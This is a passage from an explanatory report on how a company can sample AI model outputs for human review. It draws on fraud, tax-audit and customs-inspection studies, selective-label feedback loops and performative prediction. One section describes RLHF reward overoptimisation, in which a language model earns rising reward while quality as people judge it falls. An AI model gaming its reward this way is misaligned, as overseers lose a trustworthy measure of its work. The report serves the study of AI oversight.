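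|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 200 | 1 | 1.92 | 0.50 | 2.42 |
| 5 days | 200 | 7 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 1.53 |
| 5 days | 400 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.30 |
| 1 day | 200 | 7 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 1.13 |
| 5 days | 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As in the release-day check, faster verdicts help more than extra reviews. The company would only need to speed up the randomly selected reviews it uses for measurement, as long as it doesn't leave out the hard cases.

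The weak point is v. The company can't check a limit of 0.1 points a day against its own records, because the difference between two daily estimates has a standard error of about 1.4 points. It can look for slower trends over months, but a steady error rate in the past doesn't rule out a sudden change.

A small v isn't plausible on release days. The update that added 300 errors a day raised the rate by 3 points overnight, and a limit loose enough to allow for that would add 15 points of uncertainty to every estimate. The company could instead assume a small v between releases and estimate each new version's error rate from scratch, with no estimate until the first verdicts on that version come back.

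## Evidence from card fraud, tax audits and customs inspection

Fraud investigators, tax auditors and customs officers face much the same problem as the company. A model scores far more cases than people can inspect, verdicts can take months, and most cases never get one. Spending, income and trade also change over the years, and some offenders change their methods to avoid detection. Researchers have tested selection rules on real records from all three fields, which makes these the closest tested parallels to human review of AI outputs. Most of the tests date from 2018 to 2022.

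The tests mainly compare two ways of choosing which cases to inspect. Exploitation means inspecting the cases that a model rates as most likely to be fraudulent or most profitable to inspect. Exploration means inspecting other cases to gather information the model lacks. A random reserve is the simplest kind of exploration.

### One hundred card checks a day

*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) used 12 million card payments recorded over 60 days by the payments firm Worldline. Each day, about 200,000 payments arrived, roughly 0.2% of them fraudulent, and investigators could check 100.

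In some of the tests, the score was a weighted average from two classifiers:

score = w × (score from old labels) + (1 − w) × (score from recent feedback)

One classifier trained on payments old enough for their status to be reasonably certain, since cardholders often report payments they didn't make. The other trained only on payments that investigators had recently checked, so it could adapt to new kinds of fraud sooner. An AI company would find it hard to copy the first classifier, because the company can't learn whether an unreviewed answer was right just by waiting.

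Frauds were heavily concentrated at the top of the ranking:

| Score | Share of cards that were fraudulent |
|---|---|
| All cards | 0.13% |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.35% |
| Above 0.95 | 23.33% |
| Above 0.99 | 61.90% |

If investigators checked 100 cards with scores around 0.5 each day, they would find one fraud about every three days. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of fraud, because the classifier was trained on a balanced mix of fraudulent and genuine payments. The most uncertain cards, those with about a 50% chance of fraud, had scores near 0.99. A company that uses uncertainty sampling should therefore convert scores to actual error rates first.

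Carcillo and colleagues compared several strategies for choosing which payments to check against checking the 100 riskiest. Replacing five of the 100 with random payments significantly lowered precision, the share of frauds among the 100 top-ranked payments. Replacing five with payments the model was uncertain about didn't help either. Carcillo and colleagues attributed this to the rarity of fraud and the small number of exploratory checks.

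The test was also too short for random checks to show a benefit. Five checks a day for 60 days is 300 checks, which would find 0.6 frauds on average. The result is good evidence that random checks hurt performance in the short term, but weak evidence about their value over several years.

Investigators check whole cards, so the researchers also had to combine the scores of a card's payments. Using the highest score gave the most stable results. A weighted average did worse, because harmless payments could lower the score of a card that also had risky ones. In one example, the weighted average for a card with payments scored at 0.88 and 0.87 fell from 0.88 to 0.74 when a payment scored at 0.20 was added. A company that reviews whole conversations could have the same problem if it ranks them by the average score of their answers.

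### Treating unchecked payments as genuine

The most successful change required no extra investigations. Each day, Carcillo and colleagues picked 1,000 random payments that nobody had checked, labelled them all genuine and added them to the training data. With a fraud rate of 0.2%, only about two of those labels would be wrong. Precision improved by 5.84%, and by 3.21% in the tests on whole cards. Adding about 2% of the day's payments, or 4,000, worked best.

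This probably worked because the genuine payments that investigators check are unusual ones that looked suspicious, so a classifier trained only on checked payments has few ordinary examples to learn from. Adding copies or artificial variations of genuine payments already in the training data didn't improve precision, which suggests that the variety of the new examples mattered more than their number.

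Labelling unreviewed answers as right is risky when errors are more common or their rate is unknown. Suppose the company labels 1,000 unflagged, unreviewed answers as right each day and retrains its score on them. About 11 of those labels are wrong, while reviewers find 40 errors in 200 flagged answers. After the update that added 300 unflagged errors a day, about 42 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. The company would then be retraining the score on more errors labelled "right" than errors labelled "wrong", and the mislabelled errors would be the kind the score already misses.

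Random reviews also supply ordinary examples, but with real verdicts. The company would get far fewer of these, but could use them to check whether unflagged errors are rare enough for the method to be safe.

### Tax audits that serve two purposes

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year, with different sampling rates for different groups of taxpayers, to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It runs separate audits of returns that probably understate the tax due. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether a single set of audits could serve both purposes.

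The study used the random tax audits from 2006 to 2014, so it had the audit result for every return in the test. Each year a selection rule could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000. Results arrived a year late, so the choices for 2008 relied on audits from 2006. A model used 500 features of each return to predict how much extra tax an audit would find.

Their new method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

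1. Predict the extra tax r̂ that an audit of each return would find. If desired, reserve some audits for the highest predictions.
2. Convert each prediction to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula ρ = 1/(1 + exp(−α(r̂ − κ))). If there are 600 audits, κ is the 600th-highest prediction, so a return at that cut-off scores 0.5.
3. Sort the returns into groups with similar scores, making each group large enough to fill all the remaining audits.
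4. Give each group a probability in proportion to its average score.
5. For each audit, draw a group according to these probabilities, then draw a return at random from that group.
6. When the results arrive, weight each one by the inverse of its selection probability to estimate the average for all returns. Then retrain the model.

The setting α controls the balance between revenue and measurement. If α is close to zero, all scores are close to 0.5 and the selection is nearly random. If α is large, almost all audits go to returns above the cut-off.

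Suppose there are 1,000 returns and 100 audits:

| Group | Returns | Average score | Expected audits | Selection probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 0.60 | 80 | 40% | 2.5 |
| Middle | 320 | 0.12 | 16 | 5% | 20 |
| Low | 480 | 0.03 | 4 | 0.8% | 120 |

If one of the four audits in the low group finds $5,000 of unpaid tax, it adds $600,000 to the estimated total. The method can limit such jumps by setting a minimum audit probability for each group. With 12 audits instead of four in the low group, the weight of each audit falls from 120 to 40, but fewer audits go to returns that probably have a lot of unpaid tax.

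Henderson and colleagues repeated the test on 20 subsets of the returns. In the table, bias is the gap between the average estimate and the true value, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimates.

| Method | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only (greedy) | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
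| Adaptive Bin Sampling, smaller spread | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| 90% greedy and 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Same audits, estimate from the random 10% only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Random only | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found over three times as much tax as random selection, and its revenue was statistically indistinguishable from that of greedy selection. The bias in its estimates was only 0.4% because some were much too high and others much too low, and these errors cancelled out across the 20 runs. With bias and spread combined, a single estimate typically missed the true value by about 31%, compared with 19% for greedy selection.

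Low bias becomes an advantage when several estimates are averaged. The average of four independent estimates from Adaptive Bin Sampling would typically miss by about 16%, compared with 17% for greedy selection. The gap would widen with more estimates, because averaging doesn't remove greedy selection's bias, so its error can never fall much below 16%.

By the same measure, the most accurate single estimate came from choosing 60 of the 600 audits at random and using the model to predict the rest. Its error was typically about 10%, smaller than with 600 random audits. Henderson and colleagues still consider such estimates unacceptable for many public agencies, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. A later method by Zrnic and Candès removes the bias by adding weighted corrections to the model's predictions.

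In one of the clearest measurements of a random reserve's cost and benefit, revenue was $2.3 million (about 5%) lower with the 60 random audits, although this difference could be due to chance. The audits cut the bias of the model's estimate from 16.4% to 6.1%.

Greedy selection may have found so much tax without deliberate exploration because its mistakes and yearly changes in the returns gave it enough variety. Henderson and colleagues warn that this might not be true in a larger population.

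They also tested a method that gave extra priority to returns for which parts of the model gave different predictions. It selected more high earners for audit than greedy selection did, but the audits found no more tax. The model's errors were larger for some kinds of return than for others, and the method couldn't separate natural variation from gaps in the model's knowledge. Uncertainty scores for LLM answers have the same limitation.

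### Customs inspections that stop learning

Exploration had a much larger effect on customs inspection. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) used several years of import records from three African countries, labelled M, N and T. Officers there had inspected nearly everything, so the researchers knew which items were fraudulent even when their simulated systems skipped them.

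Each week, a model called DATE chose items for inspection and then trained on the results. The inspection rate started at 100% and fell to 10% over the first weeks. DATE had also been tried in practice at two Nigerian ports, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI to Detect Customs Deception Introduced*. Kim and colleagues write that piloting DATE showed them how badly drift could damage the model.

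The table compares inspecting only the riskiest items with choosing 10% of the inspected items at random. It shows the revenue secured in the last 13 weeks, as a share of the maximum that the same number of inspections could have secured.

| Country | Riskiest items only | 90% riskiest, 10% random |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.596 | 0.615 |
| N | 0.832 | 0.840 |
| T | 0.156 | 0.567 |

Random inspections made little difference in M and N, but they more than tripled revenue in T, where trade had changed considerably. For example, a new country was the main source of one group of goods from 2017.

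In the detailed figures for T, the benefit of exploration came almost entirely from improving the model's later choices. Over five years, the systems with and without exploration each inspected about 411,000 items. The first system used 41,100 of its inspections for exploration. These found fraud only 5.8% of the time and brought in about $7 million, or 1.4% of the system's total revenue. The other 90% of its inspections found fraud 30% of the time, compared with 12% for the system without exploration. Exploration raised total revenue from about $155 million to $535 million.

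Without exploration, the system kept selecting the same importers for inspection. Its inspections covered only 1,392 importers, whereas the exploratory inspections alone covered 8,744. One importer had declared 59 items since 2015, eight of them fraudulently, before an exploratory inspection uncovered a fraud in August 2017. The retrained model then detected later frauds by the same importer, but the system without exploration never did.

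In T, more sophisticated exploration hardly improved on random choice. Methods that selected uncertain and varied items raised the revenue score from 0.567 to at most 0.577. On artificial data covering a single year, random exploration scored slightly lower than no exploration (0.291 compared with 0.303). Exploration therefore seems to need both drift and time to improve results, and the card fraud test covered only 60 days.

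### Why looking for the likeliest fraud can mislead a model

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) uses simulated insurance claims to show that a model can stop learning even without drift. Each claim has two characteristics with values between 0 and 1. The chance of fraud rises with each, and both have a true weight of 1.

If an insurer always investigates the claim most likely to be fraudulent, every claim it picks has both characteristics equal to 1. From the results, it can learn that the two weights add up to 2, but not how large each one is. If it starts by guessing weights of 2 and 1, its estimates settle at about 1.5 and 0.5, and more investigations of the same kind never correct them. It then gives a claim with only the first characteristic an 82% chance of being fraudulent and a claim with only the second a 62% chance, although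 the true chance is 73% for both.

Revelas and colleagues propose picking claims to investigate at random, giving likely frauds a higher chance. In their simulations, the estimates then reached the correct values. They haven't proved that this always works. Real claims also vary more than the simulated ones, so an insurer would rarely investigate identical claims repeatedly.

They prove that the insurer can fit its model to selected claims without weighting them if the selection depends only on earlier results and the model has the right form. A company can therefore train a score on selected verdicts if they are varied enough, but it still needs the selection probabilities to estimate its overall error rate.

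### Adapting the amount of exploration

The best share of exploration differs between countries and over time. Mai, Hoang and colleagues developed ADAPT, a method that adjusts this share automatically, in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2021). They tested it with a different fraud model on the same three countries and a fourth, country C.

ADAPT first compares new import declarations with those from the previous four weeks to produce a drift score between 0 and 1. It uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other.

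The method then chooses an exploration share within 0.25 of that score. If the drift score is 0.30, it can choose any share from 5% to 55%, in steps of five percentage points. It favours shares that led to high precision in the past. After the inspections, it compares their precision with a running average and updates its preference for the share it used. (The published pseudocode has a minus sign that would make it favour the shares with the worst results, but the paper's general formula has the correct sign.)

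These results cover the last six months and show precision divided by the highest achievable precision. The best fixed share was identified in hindsight.

| Country | Random only | Riskiest only | Best fixed share of exploration | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.30 (20% exploration) | 0.30 |
| T | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 (10% exploration) | 0.39 |
| M | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.96 (no exploration) | 0.87 |
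| N | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.87 (no exploration) | 0.86 |

In T, inspecting only the riskiest items ended up no better than inspecting at random. ADAPT was almost four times as precise, and on goods from new importers it secured 13.2% of the possible revenue, compared with 1.1%. In M, however, ADAPT explored unnecessarily and lost nine percentage points of precision.

In C, inspecting only the riskiest items worked best from 2016 until 2018, when the drift score rose from about 0.05 to 0.2 and 20% exploration became the best strategy. A company that tested exploration for a few months while drift was low could easily conclude that it wasted reviews.

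Most of ADAPT's success came from the drift score. Using that score directly as the exploration share gave nearly the same precision in three of the four countries, while relying only on past precision did much worse in all four. But like any detector that uses only inputs, the drift score misses pure real drift, in which the relationship between inputs and labels changes but the distribution of inputs does not.

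*FunnelAL* (2026), which looks for items of one class in a large collection, uses a simpler rule. At first it picks only the items most likely to belong to the class, and it adds exploration once average precision over the last three recorded batches falls below 0.7. The company would need a much lower threshold, because only 20% of its flagged answers are wrong. Even then, the rule would miss the update that added 300 unflagged errors a day, as would any check of flagged answers alone.

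A fixed share of 10% may therefore be a better starting point than either rule. It was the best choice in T, and in the tests by Kim and colleagues it did not noticeably worsen results in the countries that didn't need it.

### Where AI review differs

Verdicts are usually clearer in these fields than in the review of AI answers, where reviewers may disagree about what counts as correct. A cardholder knows whether they made a payment, and a customs officer can compare the goods with the declaration. Tax audits are less certain, and the IRS adjusts its estimates to account for underreporting that auditors miss.

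The categories in these fields are also more stable than those used to judge AI outputs. Fraudsters change their methods, but the meaning of an unauthorised payment or a false declaration changes little. A customs verdict from 2016 is therefore still correct in 2018, even if it no longer helps to predict new frauds. The standard for a good AI answer can change within months, and a new model version can change every answer at once. None of these studies tested a change in the system that produces the items.

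Exploration is also easier for the company than for a tax agency, because users don't have to do anything when the company reviews a correct answer after release. More than half of the random tax audits found less than $200, so many taxpayers went through an audit for little or no reason. Reviewing a correct answer only uses reviewer time that could have gone to a riskier one.

That cost is harder for the company to express in money than for tax and customs researchers, who can add up the revenue from every inspection and compare it with what exploration gave up. The company can easily count errors. If it replaced 20 flagged reviews a day with 20 random ones, it would catch about 3.6 fewer errors, or 9% of the usual 40. If each missed error would cost users $5, the random reserve costs $18 a day, but at $500 each it costs $1,800. The company therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the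 harm from different kinds of error before it decides how large the reserve should be.

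## When review changes the outputs that follow

Stream methods usually assume that drift comes from outside the learner. The fifth premise likewise assumes that tomorrow's questions and answers would be the same whichever 200 answers the company reviewed today. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls drift caused by a model's own predictions "performative" and all other drift "intrinsic". Review can have an effect similar to performative drift if the company uses verdicts to change the assistant, or if people change their behaviour to avoid inspection. Even if neither happens, a score trained on verdicts learns only about the answers it selected, so its estimates of the stream can become wrong without any change in the stream.

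### A score that never sees what it missed

Suppose the assistant converts currencies in 40 answers a day and gets 20 of them wrong because it uses old exchange rates. On day one, the score puts the risk of these answers at 1%, so none of them are flagged. The company reviews 200 flagged answers a day and retrains the score on the verdicts. No verdict concerns a currency conversion, so nothing in the training data raises the 1% estimate. After a year, users have received 7,300 wrong conversions that no reviewer has seen.

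Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017, and medical researchers had long studied the related problem of verification bias. Verification bias arises when only some patients get the test that settles their diagnosis. Bail is a standard example of selective labels. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases them, so its records can't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

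Retraining can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a lender with two kinds of applicant, one making up 90% of the total and the other 10%. All of them would repay, and this never changes. The lender's model is so simple that it can only rate the rarer kind's chance of repaying above 50% by rating the common kind's equally far below. With labels for everyone, the model does best by giving both kinds a 50% chance. But if the lender starts by accepting only the rarer kind, it sees only repaid loans, and retraining makes the model as confident as it can be that the other 90% would default.

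Small differences can also grow. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. The chance of visiting an area equals its share of the crimes recorded so far, and the officer records crimes only in the area visited. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets practically all the visits. If the rates are equal, the long-run split of visits is random and depends on the initial records.

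Residents' crime reports weaken this loop but don't remove it. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, if reports and discoveries have equal weight, the 10% area settles at 46% of visits, close to its 48% share of crime. If reports have a tenth of the weight of discoveries, it settles at 38%. Users' complaints could weaken the company's loop too, but only for errors that users notice, and someone who converts currency with an old rate may never notice the error.

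Inverse-probability weighting can remove the feedback loop if the police record the probability of each visit and every area has some chance of a visit. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that the second condition rarely holds under selective labels, because decision-makers find some cases so clear that they never select them.

Random reviews supply the missing chance, as long as they include answers with low scores. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) points out that in systems that choose which actions to carry out, randomising among the candidates above a cut-off gives those below it no chance of being chosen, so the rate of random checks must not depend on the score. With 50 random reviews of unflagged answers a day, the company would find a wrong currency conversion about once every ten days.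 Rare faults remain a problem, because an error type that produces one wrong answer a day would take about 190 days to find.

This has some experimental support in language-model agents. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026) studied a score used to decide which calls an agent makes, and revealed the results of some calls that would have been skipped based on the score. On average, the score distinguished useful calls from useless ones better as the share of skipped calls revealed this way rose, but the findings varied a lot between splits of the data, and the comparison ignored the cost of the extra calls.

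Valdrighi and colleagues use unlabelled cases in training without reviewing them. They train on the true labels where they have them and on a pessimistic estimate everywhere else, based on lower and upper limits for the chance of each label. In lending simulations, this gave results close to those of retraining with every label. But somebody has to supply the limits, and for the currency answers, an upper limit of 2% on the error rate would repeat the mistake in the score.

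If a reviewer picks an answer by hand because something about it looked odd, the company also can't work out its selection probability afterwards. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out the underlying problem, which is that a judge may act on information that the records leave out. The company should leave such verdicts out of its estimate of the error rate, but they can still help it find faults.

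### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study cases where using a model changes the data it later receives. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The data therefore come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ, the parameters of the model in use, rather than from the fixed distribution D usually assumed in machine learning.

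The main example in "Performative Prediction" is a biased coin, but the same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose that 70% of one group of borrowers and 30% of another would repay without any influence from the bank, and that the bank's prediction shifts each rate from that baseline, away from 50%, by a quarter of the prediction's distance from 50%. The bank first predicts 70% and 30%. Acting on those predictions moves the true rates to 75% and 25%, so the bank retrains and predicts those. The true rates then move to 76.25% and 23.75%, and after a few more rounds they settle at about 76.7% and 23.3%.

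Perdomo and colleagues call this end point "performatively stable", because retraining on the data that the model produces gives back the same model. Another model can still have a lower error. Predicting 90% and 10% would move the true rates to 80% and 20%, and the average squared error would be 0.170 instead of 0.179, even though both predictions are ten points off. The exaggerated predictions do better because they make borrowers easier to predict. A model's error can therefore fall because it influences people's behavior or because it estimates that behavior more accurately.

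They prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the model has a small enough effect on the data and the measure of error is well behaved. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends this to strong effects. It shows that if part of the signal stays the same whatever the model does, a suitably constrained form of retraining converges on the direction of that part.

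### Faults that are supposed to disappear

A company that acts on reviewers' verdicts wants to change the stream of outputs. If reviewers find that the assistant misquotes a deadline and the company corrects it, the error should stop appearing. On this view, the failure of the fifth premise is a sign that review is working, and an unchanged stream would be the cause for concern.

This is a good reply, but it makes the effect of a correction harder to measure. Suppose the company fixes a fault behind 80 of the 100 flagged errors a day. The score still flags 500 answers, but only 20 of them are now wrong, so 200 reviews find 8 errors instead of 40. The company would see the same fall if the change had only turned those 80 errors into ones the score doesn't flag, but the assistant would then still make 200 errors a day instead of 120.

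Randomly reviewing unflagged answers can show whether the fault has gone or moved, though slowly. Reviewing 50 a day for 20 days would find about 11 errors if the fault had gone and 19 if it had moved. An alarm set at 16 errors would go off 78% of the time if the fault had moved and 7% of the time if it had gone.

Version labels record which version each verdict is about. On the day of the fix, the 1,000 pending verdicts all concern the old version. If the company adds them to the training data without that label, it trains the score to detect a fault that no longer exists. Selection probabilities are little help, because they correct for which old answers reviewers saw and can't provide verdicts on answers that only the new version gives.

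### Reward models that training leaves behind

Errors are more likely to shift to where they go unnoticed when a learned score also guides the model's training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's responses, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which response people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. As training continues, the responses become less like the ones people compared. The reward may keep rising while quality, as people judge it, stops improving or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

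Collecting new judgements during training helps limit overoptimisation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training on a small language model. In each round they gathered comparisons of its latest responses to 1,000 instructions, refitted the reward model and trained the language model again. A much larger reward model made the comparisons in place of people. With only the first round of judgements, response quality collapsed once the language model had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round the collapse no longer occurred, but some overoptimisation remained, and most methods gained little after the third round.

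Pooling the judgements from every round worked better than using only the newest. This does not necessarily contradict the advice to discard verdicts on old versions, because the simulated judge never changed its standards and its old comparisons were still correct. The pool was also four times as large by the last round. When Wolf and colleagues mixed old and new judgements without increasing the total, the advantage over the newest alone was slight. Version labels are therefore useful for deciding how to use old verdicts, but they shouldn't be a reason to delete them all.

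Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, update the reward model without new judgements. They give more weight to old comparisons between responses that the current model is more likely to write than the original model was. If it is twice as likely to write one response and three times as likely to write the other, the comparison gets a weight of 6. On a summarisation task, this raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.9% to 73.6%, measured with a larger reward model.

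The reweighting may account for only part of the improvement. To keep the results from depending on a few comparisons, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights so strongly that a weight of 1,000 becomes about 1.007. They also changed a penalty that keeps the language model close to an earlier version of itself. In single runs, standard training scored 59.6%, changing the penalty alone raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The method also requires the probability that the original model assigned to each response, so a company using it has to keep that model or record the probabilities.

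*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses active learning to choose which pairs of responses to compare. For each prompt, a 9-billion-parameter model writes 16 responses. A reward model with 100 slightly different versions of its final layers predicts which response in each pair a person would prefer, and the method collects a judgement on the pair where these predictions vary most. The method updates both models after every 64 judgements. With fewer than 20,000 judgements, it matched a method that had used 200,000, all on responses from the original model. The gain comes from the frequent updates as well as the choice of pairs.

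A simulated rater answered at once. Collecting 20,000 judgements in batches of 64 takes 313 batches. If each batch instead took five days and the method waited for it, training would take more than four years. A company with slow reviewers would have to use much larger batches, so the method would choose pairs using older information.

A fixed reward doesn't always fail. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model on questions with known answers and checked its reward against the answer key on all 25,600 responses in each run. The reward's probabilities were off by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a more conventional judge, and the average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy. Questions with a single right answer probably leave less room for a model to earn a high reward without being correct. For other tasks, the company would need people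 to judge a random sample of the latest responses to find out whether the reward still matches their judgments.

### People who learn the rule

Offenders have a reason to look for whatever inspectors ignore. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) describe this in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, which covers online businesses such as Booking.com, where they worked. Fraudsters repeat the attempts that succeed more often and those that get blocked less often, so the drift they cause tends to be gradual. They also occasionally retry old attacks to see whether the business still catches them. An attack that has disappeared may therefore come back, so the company shouldn't stop checking for it altogether.

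Changes to the platform cause a different kind of drift. On the day it is released, a new payment page changes the data for everyone who sees it, honest or not. An update to one detector can also change what reaches the next. If a login check starts to stop more fraudsters, a different mix of customers reaches the payment check. Tax and colleagues list distinguishing these changes from new attacks as an open problem.

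Version labels help because platform changes have dates. Businesses often release a change to a fraction of users first, and comparing users with and without it on the same day separates its effect from any general trend in fraud. The comparison doesn't identify the cause of a slow trend in both groups, which could be adaptation or seasonal change.

Standard drift detectors can't identify the cause either. Gower-Winter and colleagues found that DDM missed performative drift in all their simulations, because the feedback lowered the classifier's error rate, and DDM reacts only when that rate rises. Their own method is an experiment that assigns alternating predictions to different kinds of item, whether or not the predictions are correct, and checks whether each kind becomes more or less common in response. It worked well when the effect was strong but failed on card payments, where only 0.17%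 were fraudulent. The method also requires deliberately making some wrong predictions. A company could instead alternate its inspections, checking one type of request closely for two weeks and then another, to see whether misuse moves away from the type under inspection.

People can easily adapt to a predictable review rule. Suppose the assistant can approve refunds, and reviewers check every refund above $100. A customer who wants $300 for a false claim can split it into four claims of $75, and no reviewer will see them. As long as the rule stays the same, the company gets no verdicts on refunds of $100 or less, and recorded fraud falls.

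Now suppose there are 1,000 refunds below the limit each day and reviewers check 20 of them at random. Each false claim has a 2% chance of review, and knowing the rate doesn't help anyone predict which claims reviewers will pick. If someone makes 50 false claims, there is a 64% chance that reviewers see at least one. But the checks may reveal the scheme without deterring it, because a false claim of $75 still pays on average unless getting caught costs the claimant more than $3,675.

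The company's random checks take only reviewer time, but a fraud team may also lose money. Tax and colleagues describe control groups in which a business always approves a certain share of payments to learn which were fraudulent, and accepts the losses from those that were.

The company can use selection probabilities to estimate how many small claims are false under its current rule, but not how many would be false under another rule, because claimants would respond to that one too. If the company lowered its limit to $50, its past verdicts on claims of $75 would be of little use for predicting how people would behave after the change. It would have to try the new limit, record the date of the change next to each verdict, and keep checking some claims below $50 at random.
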